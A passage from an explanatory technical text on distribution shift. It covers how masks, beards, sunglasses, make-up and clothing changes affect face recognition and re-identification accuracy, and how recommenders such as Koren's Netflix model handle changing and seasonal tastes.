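Three losses guide the training. The ArcFace loss, from which the ArcFace network takes its name, rewards embeddings that separate one person from another. A second loss penalises wrong answers about the mask. The third is the average squared difference between the two identity embeddings, where uⱼ and mⱼ are the j-th numbers for the unmasked and the masked picture:

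((u₁ − m₁)² + (u₂ − m₂)² + … + (u₅₁₂ − m₅₁₂)²) ÷ 512

This loss is zero only if the mask changes none of the 512 numbers. It therefore favours features visible in both pictures, such as the eyes and eyebrows, without requiring anyone to crop the image to that region.

On the competition data, FocusFace rejected 5.75% of genuine pairs with a masked probe, against 6.01% for the ordinary network. With masks in both pictures, the figures were 5.51% and 5.93%. These differences are small. The gain of 0.26 percentage points with a masked probe corresponds to about 49 pairs, and each of the 47 volunteers contributed up to 400 such pairs, so a single volunteer could account for it. The figures also cannot be compared directly with those of Boutros and colleagues, whose uncorrected ResNet-100 rejected only 0.9% on largely the same recordings.

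Neto and colleagues also trained a version that added output layers to a frozen existing recogniser, making the network about 20% larger. Its FNMR with masked probes was 5.99%, almost the same as the ordinary network's. This version has the advantage of keeping the original embedding available for unmasked faces, and its mask output indicates which embedding to use.

### Switching to the eye region

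A more direct solution is to ignore the covered part of the face. Ngan and colleagues sketched such a system in the November 2020 report, using the periocular region, which is the area around the eyes:

1. A mask detector checks each image.
2. From an unmasked face, the system extracts one set of features for the whole face and another for the periocular region.
3. From a masked face, it extracts periocular features only.
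4. It compares whole faces if both images are unmasked, and periocular regions in every other case.

An old passport photograph then works as a reference for both masked and unmasked travellers, since the system can compute both sets of features from it. Computing both takes longer, and NIST raised its time limit for extracting features from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds so that algorithms could handle both kinds of face, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face biometrics accuracy update shows same top vendors*.

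This design could also explain how the algorithms from Idemia and Pensees kept their FMR roughly constant when both faces were masked. Comparing only the area around the eyes leaves out most of the mask, so similar masks do little to make two strangers look alike. The two algorithms also had about the same FNMR whether one or both faces were masked, which would be expected if they compared the same area each time. But NIST tested them as black boxes, so this explanation is an inference from their results.

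To keep the false match rate (FMR) constant, the developer of an algorithm that ignores the mask must also put whole-face and periocular scores on a common scale. The two kinds of comparison produce different ranges of scores, which have to be adjusted so that a score of 0.4, for example, is equally rare among impostors in both. The operator can then keep one threshold for everyone. With most other algorithms, the operator would need a separate threshold for pairs in which both faces are masked, and would have to identify those pairs.

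### What happens to unmasked faces

A correction for masked faces can make unmasked faces harder to recognise. Boutros and colleagues intended their correction only for masked faces, but also tested it on unmasked ones. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of everyday photographs, it reduced MobileFaceNet's false non-match rate (FNMR) from 5.9% to 2.5% with drawn masks, but doubled the rate from 0.6% to 1.2% on unmasked pairs. Each rate was measured at a threshold that let through at most 1% of impostors in that condition.

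Whether to apply the correction to everyone depends on how many people wear masks. If 5% of a building's visitors wore masks in summer and 50% did during a winter outbreak, the overall shares of genuine visitors rejected would be as follows.

| | 5% wear masks | 50% wear masks |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| Correction for everyone | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Correction for masked faces only | 0.7% | 1.5% |

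Applying the mask correction to every face increases the overall error rate when fewer than about 15% of visitors wear masks. A building operator who turned it on in winter would have to turn it off again afterwards, and an airport with passengers from several countries might need both settings at the same gate. Using a mask detector to correct only the masked faces gives the lowest error rate in both seasons.

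The detector does not have to be perfect. Boutros and colleagues cite published detectors that are right more than 99% of the time. In the example, a detector that misclassified 1 face in 100 would raise the winter figure by only about 0.02 percentage points.

NIST, too, used both masked and unmasked photographs to test every algorithm submitted after the pandemic began. It argued that deployed systems would receive both, particularly since reference photographs on identity cards usually show uncovered faces.

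### How fast developers adapted

Some companies reduced their errors on masked faces within months. *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), a set of conference slides, shows one developer's false non-match rate (FNMR) on masked faces falling from 43% for an algorithm submitted before March 2020 to 5% for one submitted in July. The November report confirms that a few developers cut false rejections of masked faces by up to a factor of 10.

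The typical improvement was much smaller. The median FNMR on masked faces was about 25% lower among algorithms submitted after mid-March 2020 than among earlier ones. With a 25% reduction, an algorithm that had wrongly rejected 20% of masked travellers would still reject 15%.

Even the 25% may not be entirely due to work on masks, because the two medians come from different sets of algorithms, which may also differ in general quality. An algorithm could also do well without such work, since Deepglint's, one of the most accurate on masked faces, dates from before mid-March 2020. The large improvements by individual companies are better evidence of adaptation, because they were measured between successive products from the same developer.

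Neurotechnology may be a later example. Its January 2020 algorithm rejected about a third of masked travellers in NIST's test. On its product page *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, the company says that a later algorithm ranked third of 263 submissions in a NIST test for accuracy at matching masked faces with unmasked references. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't give an error rate.

### The 2021 rally

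The Department of Homeland Security's 2021 Biometric Technology Rally tested whether such progress carried over to real masks and complete systems. It tried all 50 combinations of five camera systems and ten matching algorithms on 601 volunteers. Each system had less than five seconds per person, and no staff operated the equipment.

Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* (2022) reports that the systems tested at the 2021 rally correctly identified an average of 95% of people without masks and 86% of people with them. In 2020, the median system correctly identified 93% and 77% respectively. The gap therefore shrank from 16 to 9 percentage points, but this comparison is rough because the 2020 figures are medians, the 2021 figures are averages, and the rallies tested different equipment.

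About three quarters of all errors in 2021 arose while the system was taking the photograph, and the rest during matching. If the same proportions held for masked people, about 10 of the 14 failures per 100 would have happened before any algorithm compared two faces. Better embeddings can't prevent those failures; preventing them would require a camera that finds a masked face and takes a usable picture within the time allowed.

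At the rally, systems also correctly matched people with lighter skin 97% of the time and people with darker skin 93% of the time. The best system made no errors with darker-skinned volunteers, so the difference was avoidable. Biometric Update doesn't break these figures down by mask-wearing, so it is unclear whether masks widened the difference.

### Face ID

Apple's Face ID unlocks an iPhone when its owner looks at the screen. From May 2020, the iOS 13.5 software showed the passcode screen straight after a swipe if the phone detected a mask, which saved the owner a wait but did not improve recognition. In March 2022, iOS 15.4 added an optional mode that recognises a masked owner from the area around the eyes.

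Using Face ID with a mask requires an iPhone 12 or later, and the owner's eyes must be visible to the camera, according to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*. Face ID projects thousands of invisible dots to measure the depth of the face and also takes an infrared image, which gives it more information than the webcam photos in NIST's data. When the owner is wearing a mask, Face ID always checks that their eyes are open and directed at the phone.

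Existing Face ID users had to scan their faces again to turn on the mask mode, probably because of what the phone stores. Apple describes the enrolled data as mathematical representations of the face, and a phone that keeps only a representation of the whole face can't extract the eye region from it. A border agency that keeps passport photographs can compute new templates from them without taking new pictures.

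Apple claims that a random person has a less than 1 in 1,000,000 chance of unlocking someone else's phone, with or without a mask, if the owner has enrolled one appearance. Its support pages don't describe the test behind this figure or report how often the phone rejects its masked owner, which is the error that masks mainly increase. A stricter threshold could keep false matches rare by rejecting the owner more often, so the claim alone doesn't show how reliably the phone unlocks for its masked owner.

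In its security guide, *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords*, Apple acknowledges that the risk is higher for twins, siblings who look like the owner and children under 13, and that a mask increases it further in these cases. For some additional protection, the mask mode is available for only 6.5 hours after the owner unlocks the phone with the passcode, an Apple Watch or a face match, and each new unlock restarts the limit. Someone who sleeps through the night and puts on a mask before unlocking the phone may therefore have to enter the passcode.

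### Masked-face testing since 2020

A search in October 2026 found no full NIST publication on masks later than the November 2020 report. According to the conference slides, another report, on one-to-many searches, was due in early 2021. But NIST's web page *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, last updated in March 2025, still presents the November 2020 report as its publication on the subject.

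The test continued after the reports stopped. It still existed in July 2023, when it took the name FRTE Face Mask Effects, which Neurotechnology's page uses. There is little evidence of it after that. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a page updated in April 2025, lists submission limits for several tests but none for masks. This isn't conclusive, because the mask test had used algorithms that developers submitted for ordinary one-to-one matching, so it may not have needed its own limit.

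In August 2025, NIST suspended all its face tests until 8 September to upgrade its computers and introduce new datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. One-to-one testing has since resumed. *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, also from Biometric Update, covers a 2026 round with more than 350 algorithms. It lists results for police mugshots, visa portraits, border pictures and kiosk pictures, but none for masked faces. The search found neither a 2026 NIST result for masked faces nor an announcement that NIST had ended its masked-face test, so the test's current status is unknown.

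## Changes in hair, make-up, glasses and clothing

Beards, haircuts, make-up and clothes usually change more slowly than mask-wearing did in 2020, and they affect image models in two ways. One person may look different in two photographs, for instance because he has grown a beard since his passport picture was taken. A whole population may also take up a new style, so that many people look unlike those in the older pictures used to train a model. For a system that checks identity, both changes are covariate shift, as mask-wearing was.

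### Beards and haircuts

*Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias* (Ozturk, Bezold and colleagues, 2023) measures how beards affect similarity scores. It points out that a border officer can ask a traveller to take off a mask, but not to shave. The researchers used front-facing, evenly lit photographs of 8,835 white and 8,839 African-American men. A network marked the facial hair in each photograph, and the researchers sorted pairs of photographs by how much of the image the hair covered. A face counted as clean-shaven if facial hair covered less than 0.1% of the image. A beard counted as large if it covered at least 10% in pairs where only one face had a beard, and at least 15% in pairs where both did.

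Among white men, two pictures of the same man had a mean similarity of 0.67 if he was clean-shaven in one and had a large beard in the other, and 0.74 if he had a large beard in both. Growing or shaving a beard therefore lowers the genuine score more than having one does.

Beards also affect comparisons of different men. The researchers used half of the men to set thresholds, aiming for 10 false matches per 100,000 comparisons, and measured the false match rate (FMR) on the other half. They tried one threshold for all pairs, then a separate one for each kind of pair.

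| False matches per 100,000 comparisons | White men, one threshold | White men, separate thresholds | African-American men, one threshold | African-American men, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean-shaven | 13 | 10 | 26 | 10 |
| One clean-shaven, one with a large beard | 4 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Both with large beards | 100 | 12 | 36 | 10 |

With a single threshold, two white strangers were about 25 times as likely to be falsely matched when both had beards as when one was bearded and the other clean-shaven. The software rates strangers as more alike when they have similar beards, just as it does when both wear masks. Separate thresholds removed most of the difference, although the final figure for African-American men is uncertain because two of the five random splits produced no false matches.

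The separate threshold for mixed pairs is more lenient, so it also makes the system less likely to reject a man who has shaved since his reference photograph. Few men in this collection needed that leniency, as the equal error rate over all pairs was only about 0.005%. Ozturk and colleagues wanted more genuine pairs before analysing false rejections in detail. With hurried pictures taken at a border, genuine pairs would score closer to the threshold, so a drop in score would more easily cause a false rejection.

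In *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics*, Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2021) report an apparently conflicting result. They tested two networks on 3.3 million pictures of about 9,000 people, and both recognised faces with beards better than faces without. But they compared bearded faces with one another, and clean-shaven faces with one another, so the result is little evidence about men who grow a beard or shave one off. They suggest that many men keep a beard for years. If so, the beard helps to identify them until they shave.

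Hair on the head also affects recognition. In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) found that two pictures of the same woman got lower match scores when hair filled less than a quarter of one and more than half of the other than when the amounts were similar. Terhörst and colleagues found that a fringe made recognition worse for both networks they tested, probably because it hides part of the face.

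### Ageing

Faces also age, which can lower scores just as changes in fashion or habit can. A man whose beard differs between two pictures has probably had more time to age between them than a man who looks the same in both. Ozturk and colleagues sorted their pairs by beard and race, but not by the years between the pictures, so some of the drop from 0.74 to 0.67 may be due to age. Baldness is even harder to classify because, as Bhatta and colleagues note, it can be a choice, a result of age or a medical condition.

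The right remedy for a recognition error depends on its cause. A newer reference photograph deals with both a beard and ten years of ageing, but training on more pictures of beards helps only with the beard. To measure the two effects separately, a tester can compare pairs of photographs taken the same number of years apart, or alter a single feature in an existing photograph.

### Glasses

For *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a commercial photo app to add dark sunglasses to 15,088 good-quality portraits. For 575 white women and 575 white men, they searched a database of their older pictures using each person's most recent one, first as taken and then with the sunglasses. The person's age is the same in both versions, so any difference in the results comes from the sunglasses.

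The table gives the share of searches in which the best match was a different person. The searches used AdaFace, a newer network related to ArcFace.

| Change to the probe | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Sunglasses | 0.5% | 0% |
| Blur | 0.2% | 0% |
| Sunglasses and blur | 4.5% | 1.6% |

Sunglasses alone caused 3 errors among the 575 women, and sunglasses with blur caused 26. The combination is much worse because sunglasses and blur each narrow the gap between the right person's score and the highest-scoring stranger's. In a clear picture, the gap usually stays wide enough to identify someone wearing sunglasses, but surveillance pictures are often blurred already. The error rates would also rise with a larger database, which contains more strangers who might score highly.

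Tests with sunglasses drawn onto photos probably underestimate the problem, as tests with drawn masks did. In a small, older collection, real sunglasses lowered similarity more than drawn ones, perhaps because of strong reflections.

The researchers tried two repairs. Drawing sunglasses on every reference picture as well recovered between 28% and 38% of the lost margin, without any retraining. The second repair was to include more sunglasses in the training data. The researchers estimated that only 3.8% of the pictures in one widely used training collection showed dark sunglasses. In a smaller training set of 500,000 pictures, raising the share from zero to 23% cut errors among women by 43%, and by 57% when a generative model had made the added pictures. Average accuracy on five ordinary face recognition tests stayed at about 95%.

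Ordinary glasses should do less harm because they leave the eyes visible. Terhörst and colleagues found that FaceNet, the older of the two networks they tested, recognised faces with glasses less accurately, but they compared different groups of pictures rather than the same faces with and without glasses.

### Make-up

The evidence on make-up is weaker. Women have higher false non-match rates (FNMR) than men in all the collections tested in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021), and make-up is one suspected cause. Wearing make-up in only one of two pictures may lower a woman's similarity score, and the same style of make-up on two different women may raise theirs.

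*Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020) tested both ideas by removing every picture in which software detected eye or lip make-up. This left 1,001 pictures of 394 women in one of the collections. Scores for pairs of the same woman rose, which fits the first idea. Scores for different women also rose, although the second idea predicts they would fall. However, removing pictures also changes which women are in the test, so this method is less reliable than photographing the same women with and without make-up. An operator also can't work out from the shift in scores how many more women a gate would reject.

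Make-up explains at most part of the gap in face recognition accuracy between women and men. Bhatta and colleagues review earlier experiments in which a gap remained even when the pictures were balanced for make-up, pose, expression and hair over the forehead. In their own tests, the gap largely disappeared once they also accounted for beards, baldness and the amount of hair in the picture.

A face recognition system could handle make-up the way some systems handle masks. *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (2020) describes the option of detecting make-up first and then extracting features with different settings.

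### How Face ID updates a stored face

A phone sees its owner many times a day, so it can follow a growing beard in a way that a passport photograph can't. Apple's *Facial matching security* describes how Face ID does this:

1. When the owner enrols, the phone computes mathematical representations of the face, encrypts them and discards the images.
2. After a successful match, the phone may keep the new representation if its quality is good enough. It uses this for a limited number of further matches, then discards it.
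3. If a face fails to match but comes close enough to pass a second, lower threshold, the phone waits to see what the user does. If the user enters the passcode straight away, the phone takes another capture and adds its representation to the enrolled data.
4. The phone discards this addition after a limited number of matches, or earlier if the user stops matching against it. Resetting Face ID also deletes it.

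Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that the phone unlocks at a similarity of 0.60 and that the lower threshold is 0.45. An owner who shaves off a full beard scores 0.52 against the enrolled face, so the phone stays locked. Because the score is above the lower threshold, the phone saves the new capture once the owner types the passcode, and the next attempt can match it.

A score of 0.40 would not add a new representation, so the owner would have to keep typing the passcode or enrol again. A slowly growing beard may never cause a failure, because successful matches along the way keep adding newer representations.

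The risk is that someone other than the owner may know the passcode. If a brother who looks like the owner narrowly fails the face match and then types the passcode, the same rule adds his face to the stored data. At first, this only saves him from typing the passcode. It becomes more serious if the owner later changes the passcode to keep him out. Apple's list of events that delete the added data doesn't include a passcode change, so his face might keep unlocking the phone until he reaches the limit on matches.

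For most owners the benefit seems larger than the risk, since a stranger would need both a similar face and the passcode. Owners with a twin or similar-looking sibling who knows the passcode have more reason to worry, and can reset Face ID when they change the passcode. Apple says the updating keeps false acceptances to a minimum, but gives no error rate for it.

### When a whole population changes its look

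A fashion can change a system's error rate even if no individual comparison becomes harder. The single-threshold figures for white men above illustrate this, if we assume for simplicity that every man is either clean-shaven or has a large beard. If 10% have beards, both men are bearded in 1% of random pairs of strangers, and the system makes about 121 false matches per million comparisons. If beards come into fashion and 40% have them, both men are bearded in 16% of pairs, and the number rises to about 225, so the FMR nearly doubles with the same software and threshold.

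American school yearbooks show how much such fashions can change. Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015) chose them for *A Century of Portraits* because the format hardly changes while the students' appearance does. They collected 37,921 front-facing portraits of final-year students from 1905 to 2013. Their software identified the girls' hairstyles most typical of each decade, such as finger waves in the 1930s, "winged" flips in the 1960s and long straight hair in the 2000s. Smiles grew wider from the 1900s to the 1950s, narrowed in the 1960s and widened again afterwards.

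A network trained on the girls' portraits could estimate when a picture was taken. It picked the correct year out of 83 possibilities 11% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance, and its median error was four years. The team kept training and test pictures from the same school at least ten years apart so that the network couldn't rely on one school's photographer or scanner.

Some of the change in the portraits comes from a different mix of people rather than from fashion. Fewer than 10% of American 18-year-olds finished high school in the early 1900s, compared with almost 50% by the end of the 1960s, and most African Americans were shut out of standard high schools until the middle of the century.

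*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) uses the portraits to test how well models handle change over time. The model classifies the student in a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels as male or female. It trains on portraits from 1930 up to 1970 and is tested on later ones. The test measures drift, and its error rates can't be applied to deployed identity checks such as passport gates.

With ordinary training, the model correctly classified 98.0% of unseen portraits from the earlier period, but only 79.5% of those from after 1970. In the worst year its accuracy was 63%, compared with about 50% for guessing. At such a low resolution, the model probably relies heavily on the outline of the hair, which changes with fashion. But models did better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986, so distance in time alone doesn't predict how much accuracy drops.

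Yao and colleagues also tried 12 other methods, many of them designed for shifting data. On the yearbooks, six did better than ordinary training and six did worse. The best, which averages the model's parameters from several moments in training, reached 84.3%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. That gain is uncertain because the result for ordinary training varied by about 6 percentage points between runs. The same method did worse than ordinary training at predicting which patients would return to hospital, another of the benchmark's six tasks. No method consistently beat ordinary training across all six.

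### Clothes as a shortcut

Surveillance cameras often film people from behind or from too far away for face recognition to work. Person re-identification instead compares pictures of the whole body from cameras whose views don't overlap. Developers have traditionally trained these systems on datasets in which each person wears the same clothes throughout. Training favours any feature that distinguishes people, and a red jacket is easier to recognise than a person's build. The network therefore learns to use clothes as a shortcut, which fails when someone changes outfits.

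Xiao, Zhang and colleagues tested both situations in *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026). Their benchmarks included PRCC, which has 33,698 pictures of 221 people in two outfits each, and LTCC, with 17,119 pictures of 152 people in 2 to 14 outfits. The table shows the share of searches in which the best match was the right person, both for their own system, TSPL, and for CLIP-ReID, which makes no allowance for changes of clothes.

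| Right person ranked first | CLIP-ReID | TSPL |
|---|---|---|
| PRCC, same clothes | 100% | 100% |
| PRCC, changed clothes | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| LTCC, same clothes | 84.7% | 89.2% |
| LTCC, changed clothes | 36.2% | 53.6% |

Even the newer system puts the wrong person first in about a third of PRCC searches when people have changed clothes. Other 2026 results on PRCC and LTCC are no better. *QA-ReID* (2026) reports 64.1% on PRCC and 42.9% on LTCC with changed clothes. However, *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reports 96.5% on Market1501, a standard traditional benchmark. A buyer who saw only that figure would expect far too much of a system that has to recognise people on different days.

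Clothes are a useful clue when people haven't changed them, so TSPL takes an instruction indicating whether they have. During training, it learns to match each picture either to a description of the person in that particular outfit or to an average over all of the person's outfits, depending on the instruction. In a version using smaller pictures, the wrong instruction reduced accuracy on LTCC from 52.0% to 48.5% with changed clothes, and from 88.2% to 86.1% with the same clothes.

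Someone searching for a suspect often doesn't know which instruction to give TSPL. Its neutral setting, designed for this case, ranked the right person first in 81.3% of LTCC searches. That test is easier than the one with changed clothes because the stored pictures include some of the person in the same outfit.

A network that can't rely on clothes may rely on hair instead. *MSP-ReID* (2026) describes a system designed to withstand changes in both. On the PRCC dataset with changed clothes, it scored about ten percentage points higher than CAL, an earlier method that discourages the network from using clothes. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the way it handles hair.

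## Seasons, fashion and changing taste in recommendation

A change of taste is often concept drift for a recommender, because the correct prediction for the same person and item changes. Someone who ignored wide trousers last spring may buy them this spring. In face recognition, the correct answer stays the same when a man shaves off his beard, because he is still the same person.

### What goes out of date

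A recommender holds information about the past in several forms, and each can become stale on its own.

Item popularity can change within days. *Unified Ranking Across Retrieval Channels* (Gaydhani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the US retailer Target's search ranking model, which uses counts of clicks, basket additions and purchases over periods such as the previous 7, 14 and 30 days. The team built the training labels from one week at a time, because daily counts were too sparse and noisy for rare searches and two-week counts reacted more slowly to seasonal and new demand. *Long or Short or Both?* (2024) reports that a ranking model combining long and short periods improved the main search metrics in a two-week A/B test on Walmart's website.

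A user's recent history becomes outdated when the system is slow to refresh it. *KuaFu* (2026) describes a system that summarises shoppers' past behaviour. Its developers replaced one-year profiles updated monthly with two-year profiles updated weekly. Sales value was 1.37% higher (95% confidence interval 0.71% to 2.03%) than in a group that kept the old profiles. The test changed the length of the history and the refresh rate together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from fresher data.

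User and item embeddings stay fixed until the next training run. If a couple have a baby, their embedding still reflects a household without one, even though their latest purchases are nappies.

The predicted probability depends on all these inputs, but it can be wrong even when they are up to date. If shoppers of every kind become more willing to buy in December, a model trained in October will predict too few purchases.

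### Right order, wrong probability

If a model's predictions are too low by the same factor for every product, the ranking doesn't change, but the errors can still cost a shop money. Suppose a model trained in October ranks three products, and the shop earns $20 from each purchase.

| | Predicted purchase rate | Actual rate in December |
|---|---|---|
| Scarf | 4% | 8% |
| Gloves | 2% | 4% |
| Hat | 1% | 2% |

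Every prediction is half the true rate, but the items are still ranked correctly. Suppose another company offers the shop $1 each time it shows the company's advert in place of the scarf. Using the model's prediction, the shop values showing the scarf at 4% × $20 = $0.80, so it takes the advert. At the true rate, showing the scarf would have earned an average of 8% × $20 = $1.60.

A developer has to know how a system uses its predictions to judge how serious an error is. This also matters when interpreting the best-known study of changing taste, which measured errors in predicted ratings.

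### Koren's model of the Netflix ratings

In the 2000s, Netflix released more than 100 million dated film ratings for a public competition. About 480,000 customers had rated 17,770 films from one to five stars between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. In early 2004, the average rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6.

Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, built a model in which several parts of a prediction could change over time. It starts from a baseline that ignores whether a film suits the user:

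bᵤᵢ(t) = μ + bᵤ(t) + bᵢ(t)

Here μ is the average of all ratings. The user bias, bᵤ(t), is how far user u tends to rate above or below average at time t, and the item bias, bᵢ(t), is how far film i's ratings tend to be above or below average at that time. In Koren's example, which leaves out time, the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 stars more than the average film, and Joe, a critical user, gives 0.3 stars less than the average user. The baseline for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is therefore 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

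A film's popularity moves slowly, so Koren divided the six years into 30 periods of about ten weeks and gave each film a separate correction for each period:

bᵢ(t) = bᵢ + bᵢ,Bin(t)

Users needed a finer scale:

bᵤ(t) = bᵤ + αᵤ × devᵤ(t) + bᵤ,ₜ

The middle term describes gradual drift. devᵤ(t) is the number of days between t and the average date of the user's ratings, raised to the power 0.4, and is negative for dates before the average. The exponent makes the drift slow down further from the average date, so a rating 400 days away gets 1.7 times the correction of one 100 days away, rather than four times. The model learns αᵤ, the direction and speed of the drift, for each user.

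The last term is a separate correction for each day on which the user rated films. Koren had noticed that ratings from one user on one day tended to cluster around a single value. This could be due to the user's mood or to a different member of the household using the account.

The table shows how much each addition reduced the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings.

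| What can change over time in the baseline | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9799 |
| Item bias | 0.9771 |
| Item bias, and gradual drift in user bias | 0.9731 |
| The same, plus a user bias for each day | 0.9605 |

About 86% of the improvement came from the user bias. That bias adds the same amount to the prediction for every film a user might see on a given day, so it can't change the order of the films. Most of the improvement therefore comes from correcting the overall level of the predictions, which is the kind of error described in the scarf example.

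Koren modelled the biases carefully to leave a cleaner signal about which films suit which users. The full model, timeSVD++, adds a list of numbers for each film's characteristics and another for each user's preferences. The preferences can change over time in the same way as the user bias, while the characteristics stay fixed. With 200 numbers in each list, modelling change over time lowered the RMSE from 0.8911 to 0.8799.

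That is a reduction of only 1.3%, but results in the competition were very close together. The 2010 version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* reports that Netflix's own system had an RMSE of 0.9514 and that the winning entry reached 0.8554 after almost three years of work. Adding time also helped more than making the lists ten times longer, since timeSVD++ with 20 numbers per list was more accurate than the version without time was with 200.

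Koren also tried giving old ratings less weight to account for changing taste. Predictions improved as the weights declined more slowly, and were best when old ratings kept their full weight. Many old preferences persisted, and if the same people liked two films in 2001, that was still evidence in 2005 that the films were related. Gaydhani and colleagues start their counts afresh each week, but this is probably because their data is different. Target's model pools the behaviour of many shoppers for each search, so a week provides plenty of evidence, while the average Netflix user had rated 208 films in total.

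The kind of change in users' tastes may also differ between films and other products. Zafari, Moser and Baarslag (2018), in *Modelling and Analysis of Temporal Preference Drifts*, distinguished changes in a user's rating level, in which features matter to the user (genre over language, say), and in which values of a feature the user prefers (drama over comedy). Which of these changed most depended heavily on the dataset, so a developer can't assume that the pattern in film ratings will also hold for clothes.

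### He and McAuley's model of visual taste

Clothes pose an extra problem because shops constantly add new items, which have no purchase history. *Ups and Downs* (He and McAuley, 2016) uses product photographs, which are available even for new items, to model how taste in clothing changed on Amazon between March 2003 and July 2014. It treats each customer review as evidence of a purchase.

A network trained on ordinary images turned each product photograph into 4,096 numbers, f. A table of learned weights, E, then reduced these to a few visual factors. A factor might distinguish semi-formal tops from casual ones, for example. The factors for item i at time t are

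θᵢ(t) = E fᵢ ⊙ w(t) + Δ(t) fᵢ

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. The weights w(t) make each factor more or less important in a given period, as when shoppers start to care less about bright colours. Δ(t) changes how the model converts the photograph into factors. The item's photograph stays the same, but its appeal changes because w(t) and Δ(t) change. The model multiplies these factors by the user's own visual preferences and adds the results to its other terms.

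He and McAuley first tried smooth functions of time like Koren's, but these didn't work because fashion changed too abruptly. They then had the software divide the 11 years into periods, which they called epochs, by choosing the boundaries that gave the best predictions, and found that ten epochs worked best.

They measured accuracy with AUC, which here is the share of comparisons in which the model ranks an item the user chose above one the user didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

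| AUC | Women's clothing | Men's clothing |
|---|---|---|
| No photographs, no time | 0.702 | 0.710 |
| Photographs, fixed taste | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Photographs, changing visual taste | 0.812 | 0.806 |
| The same, plus changing popularity of items and categories | 0.821 | 0.808 |

Allowing the model's estimates of taste and popularity to change over time reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 21.7% to 17.9% for women's clothing and from 21.6% to 19.2% for men's. Adding photographs alone had brought a larger gain. For women's clothing items with fewer than five recorded purchases in the training data, the time-aware model reduced the share from 31.9% to 25.3%. Items with so few purchases made up about 60% of the test.

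In the model, Hawaiian shirts, black leather jackets, ski jackets and Ed Hardy T-shirts gained appeal from about 2009, which matches accounts of 1950s and 1980s styles returning to menswear. Because the researchers chose these examples themselves, the match illustrates what the model learned but does not test it.

Modelling changes in individual users' taste had little effect on the results, although user terms had mattered most in Koren's baseline. Ruining He and Julian McAuley attribute this to their data, in which most users were active only briefly and bought few items. The model could track fashions shared across users but had too little data to track each user's taste.

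### From epochs to the calendar

An epoch covers one stretch of the past, so when it ends, a model has no parameters for the next one. Seasons are easier to prepare for because what a model learns about one December can apply to the next.

Koren's equation can include this with one more term, which takes one of four values depending on whether it is spring, summer, autumn or winter:

bᵢ(t) = bᵢ + bᵢ,Bin(t) + bᵢ,season(t)

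Koren found no repeating pattern in the Netflix ratings that was strong enough to help. Shopping is more seasonal. Sousa, Ward and Alonso (2025), in *Don't forget this*, note that someone who searches for "gift" near Valentine's Day probably wants something different from someone who does so near Christmas. As with gloves in autumn, a model that takes the date as an input can learn a stable answer for each occasion.

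Newer recommenders often use a Transformer, a type of neural network that weighs each of a user's past actions when predicting the next one. A common way to include time is to rotate each action's embedding by an angle proportional to its date. If the network compares actions from dates t₁ and t₂ and uses the same factor a for both, the two rotations differ by a × (t₁ − t₂). This difference depends only on the gap between the dates, so a coat bought 300 days ago gets the same adjustment in June as in November. *T-RoPE* (2026) describes a method that, in simplified form, uses two different factors, so the difference becomes a × t₁ − b × t₂. This also depends on the dates themselves, so the network can learn yearly purchase cycles.

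In an A/B test in the shopping app Shop, T-RoPE raised the conversion rate by 0.33% (p = 0.037). If the method had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. That p-value is less convincing than it would be for a single measure chosen in advance, because conversion was the strongest of several results.

*STARS* (2025) describes a method closer to He and McAuley's changing weights. The method learns an embedding for the time of year and uses it to shift the user or item embeddings when someone opens the page. Holiday products can then move up in the rankings in December without retraining. The shift can also depend on the weather or on whether the day is a public holiday.

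### Last year's behaviour

A simpler approach is to count when people bought or searched for something in the past. Verma, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Seasonality Based Reranking of E-commerce Autocomplete Using Natural Language Queries*, used such counts at Walmart to improve the suggestions that appear while a shopper types. They score query q in month m as

V(q, m) = share of month m's searches that are for q ÷ sum of the same shares over all 12 months

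Suppose 6 in every 10,000 searches in December are for "winter hats", and the query's 12 monthly shares add up to 20 in 10,000. Its December score is 6 ÷ 20 = 0.30. A query with no seasonal pattern would score 1 ÷ 12, or about 0.08, in every month. Using shares rather than counts prevents the Christmas rise in total searches from inflating every query's December score.

Rare queries have too few searches for a reliable score, so the team trained a small network to predict the score from the words and the month. A week before Memorial Day, an American holiday in May, the old system's top suggestion for the letters "memo" was "memory foam mattress topper", while the new system's was "memorial day flowers".

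In an A/B test, the seasonal score increased the value of sales by 0.25% on iPhones and 0.34% on Android phones. Both results were significant only at the lenient threshold of p < 0.1. Walmart's system already captured some seasonality at an earlier step, so these figures measure what the score added, not the total value of accounting for seasonality.

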